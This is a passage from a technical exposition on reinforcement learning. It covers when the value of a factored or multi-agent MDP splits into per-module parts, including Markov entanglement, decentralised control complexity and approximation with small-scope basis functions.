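They call this transition independence, but if each module's state includes $s_0$, the dynamics are closed and not strictly independent, because all copies of the weather change together. The difference matters when a reward depends on several agents. Becker and colleagues compute the expected value of such a reward by multiplying the probabilities that each agent does its part. This is correct for their main example, a team of Mars rovers whose only shared feature is time, but it would be wrong with random weather. If two rovers each collect data exactly when the sun shines, and it shines half the time, the probability that both collect data is 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

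### Independence in part of the state space

A robot's two arms can collide, so each arm's position is a parent of the other's next position. The diagram must include these arrows even if collisions are rare. Pitis and colleagues argue that in most practical problems the diagram therefore has nearly every possible arrow and offers little advantage over an undivided model.

While the arms are too far apart to touch, however, they move independently. Pitis and colleagues restrict the diagram to a region $\mathcal{L}$ of states and actions and call the result a "local causal model". For the two arms,

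$$P(s' \mid s,a)=P_L(s_L' \mid s_L,a_L)\,P_R(s_R' \mid s_R,a_R) \quad \text{for } (s,a)\in\mathcal{L}$$

Pitis and colleagues use this independence to create extra training data. Their method takes two moves recorded while the arms were apart and combines the left arm's part of one with the right arm's part of the other. It keeps the combination only if the arms are also apart in the new situation. With $n$ recorded moves and $m$ independent parts, there are up to $n^m$ combinations, so 1,000 moves by a two-armed robot could give up to a million. They report that the extra data significantly improved learning on tasks with this structure, including tasks where the agent had only a fixed set of recorded experience.

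This method needs more than closed dynamics. In the power-surge example, combining a step where both machines survived with one where both failed produces a step where only one failed, which never happens. Pitis and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that disturbances are independent.

Local independence also applies to only one step at a time. Arms that are apart now can meet ten steps later, and the task may require it, for instance if one arm has to pass an object to the other. So a learner that can predict the next step separately for each arm may still need to plan for both together.

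### The choice of variables

Whether dynamics are independent depends on how one describes the state. Let $p$ and $q$ be the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, in degrees above the temperature outside. Heat leaks outdoors and through the shared wall, so that each hour

$$p'=0.7p+0.2q, \qquad q'=0.2p+0.7q$$

Neither room's temperature is enough to predict its own next value. But the sum $u=p+q$ and the difference $v=p-q$ follow

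$$u'=0.9u, \qquad v'=0.5v$$

so each can be predicted without the other. Apart from scale and sign, this change of variables is a rotation of the axes by 45 degrees. Rotating back creates the links again. (Random disturbances of the same size in both rooms stay independent under the rotation if they are independent and normally distributed.)

The other premises have to hold in the same variables. If the discomfort penalty is $p^2+q^2$, it equals $(u^2+v^2)/2$, so the reward is additive in both descriptions. If the penalty is $|p|+|q|$, the reward is additive over rooms, but in the new variables the penalty becomes the larger of $|u|$ and $|v|$, which is not additive. A heater in either room changes both $u$ and $v$, so modules for the sum and the difference would have to share the heaters.

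Whether transitions are independent can also depend on the level of detail the modeller chooses. In another example from Becker and colleagues, unmanned aircraft gather information over a grid where each square represents a mile of airspace. Several aircraft can occupy one square without interfering with each other, so their movements are independent. On a grid with much smaller squares, they could collide.

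Dietterich and colleagues try to find suitable variables from data. Their method looks for a function that extracts the largest possible exogenous part from the raw state under two constraints. The action and the rest of the state must give almost no further information about the exogenous part's next value, and the two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original state.

Leaving out a common cause can make independent modules look linked. Suppose two solar panels share the same weather, which is sunny half the time and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. Each panel's output is high with probability 0.8 on a sunny day and 0.2 on a rainy day, independently of the other panel. If only the outputs are recorded, panel A is high 71% of the time after a day when both panels were high, but 50% of the time after a day when A was high and B was low. B's output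 helps predict A's only because it is evidence about the weather, so it adds nothing once the record includes the weather.

### Links that come from the policy

Physically independent modules can also become linked through the way someone controls them. Return to the two machines with separate failures, and suppose that the operator keeps B idle as a spare until A fails. B's chance of failing is then 0 while A is up and 0.1 afterwards. The probabilities $P_B(s_B' \mid s_B,a_B)$ have not changed, but B's action now depends on A's state:

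$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)=\prod_i P_i\big(s_i' \mid s_i,\pi_i(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(s)$ is the action for module $i$ under the joint policy $\pi$. If each $\pi_i$ depends only on $s_i$ and the dynamics are independent, the modules stay independent under the policy. Otherwise the modules can be more strongly linked in the controlled system than in the physical one. Chen and Peng therefore define their measure, Markov entanglement, for the transitions under a given policy.

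A shared signal can have a similar effect. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it does not. The weather need not affect how either robot moves, but it makes their destinations perfectly correlated. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude such signals from their analysis and leave them as an open problem.

### Transition-independent decentralised problems

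The terms "transition independence" and "reward independence" come from research on decentralised control, where a team plans together but each agent then acts on its own partial view of the state. Becker and colleagues also define observation independence, under which an agent's observation depends only on its own action and its local states before and after that action. If all three hold and every agent sees its whole local state, the problem splits into separate MDPs. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) treats each agent's observation as its local state, which makes transition and observation independence the same condition.

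Becker and colleagues define reward independence more broadly than additivity, allowing any function of the local rewards that goes up exactly when one of them goes up. This definition is too broad when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the total reward is the sum of the square roots of the local rewards, and one agent can choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has the higher expected local reward, 5 against 4, but it adds an average of only 1.58 to the total, while the certain option adds 2. With a plain sum, local and total rewards can't conflict in this way.

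Their paper is mainly about teams with independent transitions and observations but a joint reward. In the rover example, three rovers explore neighbouring areas, and two rovers can each visit the sites on a border. At a site worth 9, a second visit adds nothing. At a site worth 5, two sets of data are worth 15 together. The total reward is therefore the sum of what the rovers earn separately plus a correction for each site that two rovers visit, which is −9 for the first site and +5 for the second. These corrections are the mixed differences of the reward.

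Independent transitions keep this manageable, because planning for one rover requires only one probability per shared site from another's policy. If the other rover visits the redundant site with probability 0.5, collecting data there is worth $9-0.5\times9=4.5$. With these adjusted rewards, each rover faces an ordinary MDP. But the other rover's best policy depends in turn on this one's. For two agents, Becker and colleagues' coverage set algorithm finds every policy of one agent that would be best against some possible set of probabilities. It then finds the other agent's best response to each and keeps the best pair.

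This algorithm gives the exact optimum, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein's proof that it is in NP relies on the policies being small. With independent transitions and observations, an agent needs to remember only its current local state and the time. With two local states, two actions and ten steps, it has $2^{20}$ possible policies, or about a million. In a general decentralised problem, its action may depend on the whole sequence of past observations. With two possible observations per step, the corresponding number of policies is $2^{1024}$.

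The proof that the problem is NP-hard uses a much simpler case with almost no dynamics. Two agents each see a random number and choose an action, and their joint reward depends on both numbers and both actions. Finding the best pair of rules for choosing the actions is already NP-hard, so the joint reward alone is enough to make the problem hard.

Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, study the reverse case, where rewards are separate but dynamics are not, and find that separate rewards help much less than separate dynamics. They show that several classes of problem with independent rewards are NEXP-complete, as hard as decentralised control in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. In one of these classes, agents interact only by changing which actions are available. Their example is two people who act without regard to each other but share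 a single rowboat, so if one takes it across the stream, the other can't.

| What is independent | What still links the agents | Worst case over a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| transitions, observations and (additive) rewards | nothing | separate MDPs, solvable in polynomial time |
| transitions and observations | a joint reward | NP-complete |
| rewards | transitions and observations | NEXP-complete |
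| rewards, with each agent seeing its own local state | events in one agent's history that change another's transitions | NEXP-complete, but in NP if the number of such links grows only with the logarithm of the number of states |
| rewards and the effects of actions | which actions are available | NEXP-complete |

Allen and Zilberstein stress that these are worst cases and that specialised methods solve many interesting examples in reasonable time.

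*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) still relies on the same assumptions. It treats warehouse robots as independent in their movements and task rewards, so each can plan its deliveries alone. But several robots carrying large shelves can block a narrow corridor that people use, and a joint penalty for this makes the robots' rewards depend on each other again.

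The high complexity in the table comes partly from the agents' limited information. Goldman and Zilberstein note that if the agents could communicate freely and so know the full state, the team would face an ordinary MDP, solvable in time polynomial in the number of joint states. An arbitrator that sees the full state also faces an ordinary MDP.

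## When the value of the whole is the sum of the parts

The separation argument is that $V^*(s)=\sum_i V_i^*(s_i)$, where $V_i^*$ is the best value that module $i$ can achieve in its own problem. The proof is to substitute this sum into the joint Bellman equation and check that the equation holds.

### Proof of the separation argument

With the sum in place of $V^*$, the quantity to maximise over joint actions is

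$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_i V_i^*(s_i')$$

This formulation already relies on premise 4 (coverage), because it treats the module states together as the whole state and $R$ as everything that matters.

Premise 1 (additive reward separability) replaces $R(s,a)$ with $\sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i)$. Premise 2 (independent dynamics) simplifies the other term. Independent dynamics are also closed, so averaging $V_i^*(s_i')$ over all joint next states requires only $P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$. Since all modules use the same $\gamma$, the terms for each module can be collected:

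$$\sum_i\Big[R_i(s_i,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s_i'}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,V_i^*(s_i')\Big]=\sum_i Q_i^*(s_i,a_i)$$

Premise 3 (freely combined actions) deals with the maximum. No joint action can make this sum larger than $\sum_i\max_{a_i}Q_i^*(s_i,a_i)$, because no term can exceed its own maximum. If every combination of actions is possible, the modules can all take their best actions at once and reach that bound. Therefore

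$$\max_a\sum_i Q_i^*(s_i,a_i)=\sum_i\max_{a_i}Q_i^*(s_i,a_i)=\sum_i V_i^*(s_i)$$

and the sum satisfies the joint Bellman equation. (If a shared resource rules out some combinations, the first equality can fail, and the sum is then only an upper bound.)

The equation has no other solution. Applying its right-hand side to any two functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma < 1$, but applying it to two solutions leaves both unchanged, so their difference must be zero.

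The proof requires less than premise 2, because it uses each module's own next-state probabilities but never the joint probability of what happens to two modules. Closed marginal dynamics are therefore enough, which is why the shared power surge left the value of the two machines at 10.53.

### The value of a fixed policy

Often the policy is already given and the task is only to find its value. There is then no maximum to take, so premise 3 drops out, and the question is when

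$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s_i,a_i)$$

Part of the answer is simple. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of components, then the Q-function of a fixed policy is the same weighted sum of the components' Q-functions. This follows from the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and it requires nothing of the dynamics. (Optimal values don't add up in this way, because each component may have a different best policy.)

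But each component's Q-function in this result still depends on the full state and the joint action. Even if A's reward depends only on A, A's expected reward ten steps from now may depend on B's current state. The remaining question is when A's expected future reward is independent of B.

### Combinations of independent systems

Chen and Peng answer this for two modules. Let $x$ be the state and action of module A, and $y$ the state and action of module B. Under a policy $\pi$, the pair $(x,y)$ moves at random with transition matrix

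$$P^\pi(x',y'\mid x,y)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')$$

Their condition is that this matrix has the form

$$P^\pi=\sum_j c_j\,P_A^{(j)}\otimes P_B^{(j)}, \qquad \sum_j c_j=1$$

where every $P_A^{(j)}$ and $P_B^{(j)}$ is a transition matrix for one module. The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other:

$$(M\otimes N)(x',y'\mid x,y)=M(x'\mid x)\,N(y'\mid y)$$

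The tensor product of two transition matrices describes two modules that move independently. For the two machines with separate failures, each machine's matrix has the row $(0.9,\,0.1)$ for "up" and $(0,\,1)$ for "down". The first row of the tensor product is $(0.81,\,0.09,\,0.09,\,0.01)$, which gives the probabilities that both stay up, only A stays up, only B stays up, and both fail.

With the shared surge, the first row is $(0.9,\,0,\,0,\,0.1)$. The matrix is no longer a single tensor product, but it is a combination of two. Let $I$ leave a machine as it is and let $D$ destroy it. Then

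$$P=0.9\,(I\otimes I)+0.1\,(D\otimes D)$$

Chen and Peng call a system separable if its transition matrix has such a form and entangled otherwise, by analogy with quantum physics. (They also measure how far an entangled system is from a separable one, which bounds the error of a sum.)

To see why the condition is sufficient, write $r_A$ for the list of A's rewards and $e$ for a list of ones. Then $r_A\otimes e$ is A's reward as a function of $(x,y)$, with the same value for every $y$. The expected reward one step later is

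$$P^\pi(r_A\otimes e)=\sum_j c_j\,\big(P_A^{(j)}r_A\big)\otimes\big(P_B^{(j)}e\big)=\Big(\sum_j c_j P_A^{(j)}r_A\Big)\otimes e$$

The second equality holds because the rows of a transition matrix sum to 1, so multiplying $P_B^{(j)}$ by a list of ones returns the list of ones. Chen and Peng call this step "absorbing". The result again has the same value for every $y$, so the same argument applies at each further time step. A's expected reward any number of time steps ahead therefore depends only on $x$, and so does the discounted total. The same argument for B gives $Q^\pi(x,y)=Q_A(x)+Q_B(y)$.

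The combined matrix $P_A=\sum_j c_jP_A^{(j)}$ describes A's own transitions. A module that records only its own states, actions and rewards, and treats them as an ordinary MDP under a fixed policy, will therefore learn the correct $Q_A$.

### Linked actions with an exact split

Chen and Peng's main example shows that modules can be linked without being entangled. At each step, the policy activates one of two agents at random and leaves the other idle, as a ride-hailing platform might do if it assigned each order at random to one of two available drivers. The actions are perfectly correlated, since knowing one tells you the other. But with superscript 1 for active and 0 for idle, the transition matrix is

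$$P^\pi=\tfrac12\,P_A^0\otimes P_B^1+\tfrac12\,P_A^1\otimes P_B^0$$

so the Q-function splits exactly.

We can check this with two machines that earn 1 when they run and then fail with probability 0.1, and earn nothing and cannot fail when idle. A coin toss decides which machine to run, even if that machine is already down. The value $v$ of a machine that is up, before the toss, satisfies

$$v=\tfrac12\,(1+0.9\times0.9\,v)+\tfrac12\,(0.9\,v), \qquad v\approx3.45$$

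For the pair with both machines up, one machine always runs, so the joint value is $W=1+0.9\,(0.9\,W+0.1\,v)$. This gives 6.90, which is $2v$.

The value no longer splits by machine if the policy depends on the machines' states. Suppose the operator tosses the coin only while both machines work, and after one fails always runs the other. One working machine is then worth 5.26 and two are worth 7.76, much less than twice as much. The new policy is better, but machine A now runs more often once B has failed, so A's future depends on B.

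This matters for anyone who uses the separate Q-values to improve the policy. Under the coin-toss policy, the Q-value of a machine that is up is 3.79 if it runs and 3.10 if it sits idle, while the Q-value of a machine that is down is 0 either way. An arbitrator that compares the sums would therefore never run a broken machine while the other still worked. This gives a better policy, but its value is no longer the sum of separate values for each machine.

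### Negative coefficients

The coefficients $c_j$ in the examples so far are probabilities, but Chen and Peng also allow negative coefficients. The absorbing step does not depend on their sign. In quantum physics, by contrast, the coefficients in the definition of a separable state must be non-negative.

Some systems do need negative coefficients. In Chen and Peng's example, two modules each have the states 0 and 1. If both are in state 1, they move to different states, and otherwise they move to the same state. In either case, each module is equally likely to end up in 0 or 1. Let $Z$ send a module to 0, let $O$ send it to 1, and let $F$ flip its state. Then

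$$P=\tfrac12\,Z\otimes Z+\tfrac12\,F\otimes O+\tfrac12\,O\otimes F-\tfrac12\,F\otimes F$$

Starting from $(0,0)$, the first term puts ½ on $(0,0)$. The second and third each put ½ on $(1,1)$, and the last subtracts ½ from $(1,1)$, which leaves $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally likely.

No non-negative combination works, because such a combination amounts to a shared random draw that gives each module a rule for its next state, based only on its own current state. Every pair of rules that could be drawn would have to satisfy all four cases. The cases $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ require matching outcomes, so A's outcome from 1 equals B's from 0, which equals A's from 0, which equals B's from 1. The outcomes from $(1,1)$ would then also match, but that case requires them to differ.

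Physicists call this pattern a "PR box", after Popescu and Rohrlich. It is a non-signalling correlation, meaning that neither party's results reveal what the other chose to measure. When each party has two choices and two possible results, the set of these correlations has 24 corner points, according to *Exploring non-signalling polytopes with negative probability* (2014). Sixteen are pairs of fixed rules and eight are PR boxes. *Simulating all non-signalling correlations via classical or quantum theory with negative probabilities* (2013) proves constructively that every non-signalling state is a combination of product states whose coefficients sum to 1, though some may be negative. For modules, "non-signalling" means that one module's state and action do not affect the other's next step, which suggests a simpler way to state Chen and Peng's condition.

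### The condition as closed marginal dynamics

Chen and Peng don't state their condition in terms of marginal probabilities, but one can derive that version from their proof. They describe every matrix that is orthogonal to all tensor products of transition matrices, where orthogonal means that multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. These matrices are sums of terms of the form

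$$(\varepsilon_j e^\top)\otimes W \quad\text{and}\quad W\otimes(\varepsilon_j e^\top)$$

Here $W$ is any matrix, and $\varepsilon_j$ has 1 in the first position, −1 in position $j+1$ and 0 elsewhere. A joint transition matrix is a combination of tensor products exactly when it is orthogonal to every matrix of this form.

Now let $W$ have a single 1, in row $y$ and column $y'$. Being orthogonal to the first kind of term then means

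$$\sum_{x'}P^\pi(x',y'\mid x_1,y)-\sum_{x'}P^\pi(x',y'\mid x_{j+1},y)=0$$

The first sum is the probability that B moves from $y$ to $y'$ when A is at $x_1$, and the second is the same probability when A is at $x_{j+1}$. They must be equal for every $j$, so B's next step does not depend on A at all. The other kind of term gives the same result for A. The coefficients then sum to 1 automatically, because the rows of every transition matrix do. Chen and Peng's condition is therefore equivalent to

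$$P^\pi(x'\mid x,y)=P_A(x'\mid x), \qquad P^\pi(y'\mid x,y)=P_B(y'\mid y)$$

In other words, each module's marginal dynamics over state-action pairs are closed. One can check this form of the condition directly from the transition table, without searching for a combination of tensor products. It also makes sufficiency almost obvious, because if A's state-action pair evolves independently of B, A's expected future rewards can't depend on B either.

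The condition concerns the policy as well as the physical dynamics. Adding up the probabilities of A's possible next actions shows that the physical dynamics must be closed. When they are, the condition holds if each module's action probabilities depend only on its own state. The modules' actions may still be correlated, as in the coin-toss example.

With three or more modules, Chen and Peng's definition uses products of one matrix per module, and the condition is still sufficient for the value to split but no longer necessary. Suppose A, B and C each move to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that A and B move to the same state if C is at 0 and to different states if C is at 1. Each module's own next step is a fair coin toss, so the value splits for any additive reward. But C affects whether A and B match, and no combination of three-way products can reproduce that. Separable values require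 only that each module's marginal dynamics not depend on the other modules.

### Product dynamics are sufficient but not necessary

Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar theorem under stronger assumptions. The joint dynamics must be a product, as must the policy (so that the modules choose their actions independently), the rewards must add, and the modules must share a discount factor. Zhang shows that one Bellman update then turns a sum $V_1(s_1)+V_2(s_2)$ into another such sum, with each part updated separately. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value from any starting point, including a sum, so the policy's value is also a sum.

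These assumptions are sufficient because independent modules under independent policies have closed marginal dynamics. They are not necessary, because the value is still separable in the surge example, which lacks product dynamics, and in the coin toss example, which lacks a product policy.

Another theorem in the same paper covers these cases, using a simplified model that keeps only a summary of the state. If the summary determines the reward and the probabilities of the next summary, the simplified model gives the correct value for any policy that depends only on the summary. To apply the theorem here, we treat the state-action pair $(x,y)$ as the state, fix the policy so that there is nothing left to choose, and let the summary be $x$. For A's reward, the theorem then requires A's marginal dynamics to be closed. Applying the theorem to each module and adding the results gives the split.

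Summaries also help when the state isn't made of separate parts. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) gives an example with five states and four actions, where each action has two parts but the states can't be explicitly factored. If the policy takes the same action in two particular states, the system behaves like two chains running in parallel, and the Q-function splits. The paper conjectures that its sufficient conditions can't be relaxed in general, because its proof uses all of them. That is weak evidence by itself, since a proof can assume more than it needs to. The usual proof of the separation argument, for example, assumes independent dynamics when closed dynamics would be enough.

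### Why the condition is necessary

For two modules, Chen and Peng also prove the converse. Suppose that $\gamma>0$ and that for every choice of local rewards

$$Q^\pi(x,y)=Q_A(x)+Q_B(y)$$

where $Q_A$ is computed from A's reward alone and $Q_B$ from B's reward alone. Then the system must be separable. Their proof uses the orthogonal matrices above, but there is a shorter one based on the Bellman equation.

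We first set B's reward to zero. Replacing A's reward $r_A$ with $-r_A$ reverses the sign of $Q^\pi$ but doesn't change $Q_B$, which is computed from B's reward alone. Adding the decompositions of $Q^\pi$ for $r_A$ and $-r_A$ gives zero on the left and a function of $x$ plus $2Q_B(y)$ on the right. So $Q_B$ is constant, and $Q^\pi$ is a function of $x$ alone, which we write as $q(x)$.

The Bellman equation then reads

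$$q(x)=r_A(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P^\pi(x'\mid x,y)\,q(x')$$

No other term in the equation depends on $y$, so the sum can't either. The map from rewards to functions $q$ is linear and one-to-one, so with finitely many state-action pairs every function of $x$ is the $q$ for some reward. If we choose the reward for which $q$ is 1 at one $x'$ and 0 everywhere else, the sum equals $P^\pi(x'\mid x,y)$, so this probability does not depend on $y$. Repeating this for every $x'$, and then for B, shows that both modules' marginal dynamics are closed.

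The theorem has to require that the Q-function split for every reward, because some rewards make it split whatever the dynamics are. For example, if all rewards are zero, so is the Q-function. The discount factor also has to be positive, because at $\gamma=0$ the Q-function is just the immediate reward, which is additive by assumption. Chen and Peng mention both cases as trivial exceptions.

The requirement that each part be computed from its own reward also matters. Chen and Peng construct an entangled system whose value still splits if A's part may use B's reward. In one version, A's next state is always a fair coin toss, and B moves to its first state with probability 0.7 if A is now in its first state and 0.3 if A is in its second. Suppose B earns 10 in its first state and 0 in its second, and $\gamma=0.9$. B's expected reward at the next step is then 7 if A is in its first state and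 3 if A is in its second, a difference of 3.6 after discounting. This bonus depends only on A's state, so the total value is still a sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, but a module that learns only from A's own rewards could not learn it.

### Q-values can split when state values do not

A split of the Q-function does not in general imply a split of the value function $V^\pi(s)$, although Chen and Peng write that it does. As a counterexample, suppose A and B each have a state of 0 or 1, set at every step by separate fair coin tosses. A earns 1 for acting and 0 for waiting, B earns nothing, and the policy is for A to act exactly when the two states differ.

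From the next step onwards, A acts half the time, which is worth 4.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. So $Q^\pi$ is 5.5 if A acts now and 4.5 if it waits, and it depends only on A's action. The value $V^\pi$ is 5.5 when the states differ and 4.5 when they match, with a mixed difference of

$$4.5-5.5-5.5+4.5=-2$$

so it is not a sum. The Q-function takes the present action as given, while the value function averages over the action that the policy would choose, and this policy looks at both states. The implication does hold if each module's own action probabilities depend only on its own state, as in the coin-toss example.

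### Two machines with linked failures

Marginal dynamics are no longer closed once one part's transitions depend on another part's state. Suppose machine A fails with probability 0.1 per step if machine B is up and 0.5 if B is down, perhaps because B powers A's cooling. B never changes state. Each machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it is up, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

If B is up, it earns 1 forever, which is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Machine A is worth 5.26 if B is up, as in the earlier examples, and $1/(1-0.9\times0.5)=1.82$ if B is down. This gives:

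| Machines up | Reward per step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 15.26 |
| A only | 1 | 1.82 |
| B only | 1 | 10 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The mixed difference of the reward is $2-1-1+0=0$, so the reward is additive. For the value, it is

$$15.26-1.82-10+0=3.44$$

A's value with B up differs from its value with B down by 3.44. For any sum of separate values for A and B, the errors over the four states must combine to this difference, so at least one of them is 0.86 or more.

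Omitting the 3.44 can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose someone offers to buy machine B for 12, and selling it would leave A without cooling. B's own rewards are worth 10, so a module that counted only those would sell. But the owner would then have $12+1.82=13.82$, compared with 15.26 from keeping both machines.

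## Why sparse links still spread through the value function

In the last example, a single link between two machines made the value non-additive. Even when the reward is a sum of small-scope functions and each variable has only a few parents, the value may not be a sum of small-scope functions that each cover a machine and its parents. Guestrin and colleagues call the belief that it will be tempting but wrong. They credit the point to a 1999 paper by Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr, who found that even trivial factored problems can have value functions without the structure of the model.

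### Unrolling the ring

Guestrin and colleagues' ring of computers shows what goes wrong. Each computer is affected by one neighbour, which I'll call "upstream" here only in the sense that failures spread from it. If nobody reboots anything, the probabilities are:

| Upstream neighbour | Computer itself | Chance of being up one step later |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.95 |
| down | up | 0.475 |
| up | down | 0.0475 |
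| down | down | 0.0238 |

With $x_i=1$ if computer $i$ is up and 0 if it is down, one formula covers the table (the last entry is rounded):

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i' \mid x]=0.02375\,(1+x_{i-1})(1+19x_i)$$

To look two steps ahead, we can replace $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ on the right by their expected values given the state one step earlier, because the computers' next states are independent once the current state is fixed. The result depends on three computers, since the expected value of $x_{i-1}$ depends on $x_{i-2}$. Each further step brings in one more computer, so after $k$ steps the expected reward from a computer depends on its own starting state and those of $k$ others. In a ring of ten, nine steps bring in all of them. The value function adds up the rewards from all future steps, so it depends on the whole ring.

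You can also see this by unrolling the dynamic Bayesian network, which means drawing a copy of it for each time step, and then following the arrows backwards.

The distant computers also interact. Suppose three neighbouring computers are linked so that 1 affects 2 and 2 affects 3, and computer 2 is up. If computer 3 is up now, its chance of being up two steps later is 0.88 if computer 1 is up and 0.67 if computer 1 is down. If computer 3 is down now, the chances are 0.09 and 0.07. A failure of computer 1 therefore lowers computer 3's chance of being up by 0.21 if computer 3 is up now and by 0.02 if it is down, so the mixed difference is 0.19.

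The interaction keeps spreading until it covers the whole ring. Multiplying out the formula gives a sum of products of the $x_i$, all with positive coefficients. Each further step replaces every $x_i$ with another such sum, so longer products appear and no terms can cancel. In a ring of ten, the value of never rebooting therefore contains the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ with a positive coefficient. A sum of functions that each depend on at most nine computers cannot contain that product, so this value cannot be written as such a sum.

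The best policy can depend just as much on the whole ring. Guestrin and colleagues note that the choice of which computer to reboot may depend on the status of every machine.

### Wide scope without interaction

Influence can spread through the whole ring and still leave the value additive. Suppose each computer keeps its status with probability 0.8 and copies its upstream neighbour's with probability 0.2. Then

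$$\mathbb{E}[x_i' \mid x]=0.8x_i+0.2x_{i-1}$$

which contains no products. A working computer adds 0.8 to its own expected status and 0.2 to its downstream neighbour's, so the expected number of working computers never changes. If each earns 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, the value is exactly 10 for every computer that is up now.

As in Chen and Peng's entangled system whose value still splits, a module that learned only from its own computer's rewards would learn the wrong value. In a long ring, it would assign its computer 3.57 instead of 10, because it would miss the 6.43 that comes from rewards earned downstream. The value is additive here because the parents' effects add up, whereas in Guestrin and colleagues' ring they multiply.

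### Problems with no compact solution

Perhaps the value function has a compact form of some other kind. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, show that this can fail too. Earlier results had established that good policies for factored problems are hard to compute, which left open the possibility that every such problem has a short solution that is merely hard to find. (A colouring of a map is like this, being easy to write down once someone has found it.)

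Allender and colleagues assume that PSPACE is not contained in P/POLY. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and P/POLY is the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. They call the assumption standard and widely believed, but nobody has proved it. If it holds, there is a family of factored problems in which, for infinitely many sizes, no polynomial-size circuit computes a policy whose expected reward is within a polynomial factor of the best. Polynomial-size circuits can compute all the standard parametric forms, including sums of small-scope functions.

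The proof uses Arthur–Merlin games, in which a verifier with limited computing time and a coin questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, but the verifier will probably reject a false one whatever the prover answers. Every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

Allender and colleagues turn the game into an MDP. The state variables are the bits of the verifier's memory, and the agent plays the prover by sending a 0 or a 1. Each bit of memory depends on a fixed number of bits one step earlier, so the dynamics are factored. The reward depends only on the bit that records whether the verifier has accepted, so it is trivially additive. If a small circuit could play this MDP well, one could run the game many times with that circuit as the prover and accept the statement if any run succeeded. A small circuit could then solve a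 problem assumed to be too hard for small circuits.

The theorem concerns policies, though the paper's abstract also claims the result for value functions. This extension follows from the construction. Each step involves at most one coin toss, so an action leads to at most two possible next states. A small circuit for the optimal value could therefore be used to pick the best action by comparing the values of those states.

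Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar gap for constant-depth circuits. In a broad class of MDPs, these circuits can represent the transitions and rewards with polynomial size but need exponential size to represent the optimal Q-function. Both results are worst-case, so they don't rule out a good compact approximation for a particular network of computers.

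### Approximation by small-scope functions

Koller and Parr's own response in 1999 was to approximate. The exact value may lack structure, they suggested, but it is often close to a function that has it. One chooses basis functions $h_1,\dots,h_k$, each depending on a few variables, and looks for weights such that

$$V(x)\approx\sum_j w_j h_j(x)$$

For the ring, the simplest choice is a constant plus one function per computer that equals 1 if that computer is up. According to *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011), this is enough for a close-to-optimal policy on a ring of four if failures are rare. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013; first published in 2000) uses the same kind of approximation to alternately evaluate and improve policies without listing all the states.

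Guestrin and colleagues' simpler method finds the weights with a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Let $g_j^a(x)$ be the expected value of $h_j$ one step after taking action $a$ in state $x$. It depends only on the parents of the variables in $h_j$, so it also has a small scope. The program minimises a weighted average of the approximate value over all states, subject to

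$$\sum_j w_j h_j(x)\ \ge\ R(x,a)+\gamma\sum_j w_j\, g_j^a(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and } a$$

Any function that satisfies these constraints is at least as large as $V^*$ everywhere, because repeated Bellman updates can only lower it and they converge to $V^*$. Minimising then lowers it as far as the basis functions allow.

The program has few weights but one constraint for every state and action. For 40 computers, that is $41\times2^{40}$, or about 45 trillion. Guestrin and colleagues avoid listing them by noting that, for each action, all the constraints hold if the tightest one does. Finding the tightest one means maximising a sum of small-scope functions, and this can be done one variable at a time. Take the sum

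$$p(x_1,x_2)+q(x_2,x_3)+r(x_3,x_4)+t(x_4,x_1)$$

Only the last two terms involve $x_4$. For each setting of $x_1$ and $x_3$, the procedure records the highest total these two terms can reach. The resulting table, $e(x_1,x_3)$, replaces the two terms and eliminates $x_4$. Repeating this for the other variables gives the maximum. With two values per variable, trying every combination takes 63 arithmetic operations, and this procedure takes less than half as many. Since the weights are still unknown when the program is set up, each table entry becomes an extra variable in the program, with constraints that keep it at least as large as each value it is chosen from.

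For a ring of four computers this makes things worse, with 204 constraints instead of 80. But the number grows with the square of the number of computers rather than exponentially. The saving depends on the tables staying small. If every computer in a network directly affects one central machine, a function of that machine has all of them as parents, and the tables grow exponentially again. (Guestrin and colleagues handle one such network with a different representation, which exploits the fact that only one neighbour matters at a time.)

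They report results on problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. The accuracy figures come from much smaller networks, because they could compute the exact optimum only for up to ten computers. These figures also come from a slower method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. All the results use a discount factor of 0.95.

| Network | Basis functions | Error in the value | Loss from the policy |
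|---|---|---|---|
| star, one server and up to six clients | single computers | 12% | none |
| one-way ring of eight | neighbouring pairs | about 10% | 6% |
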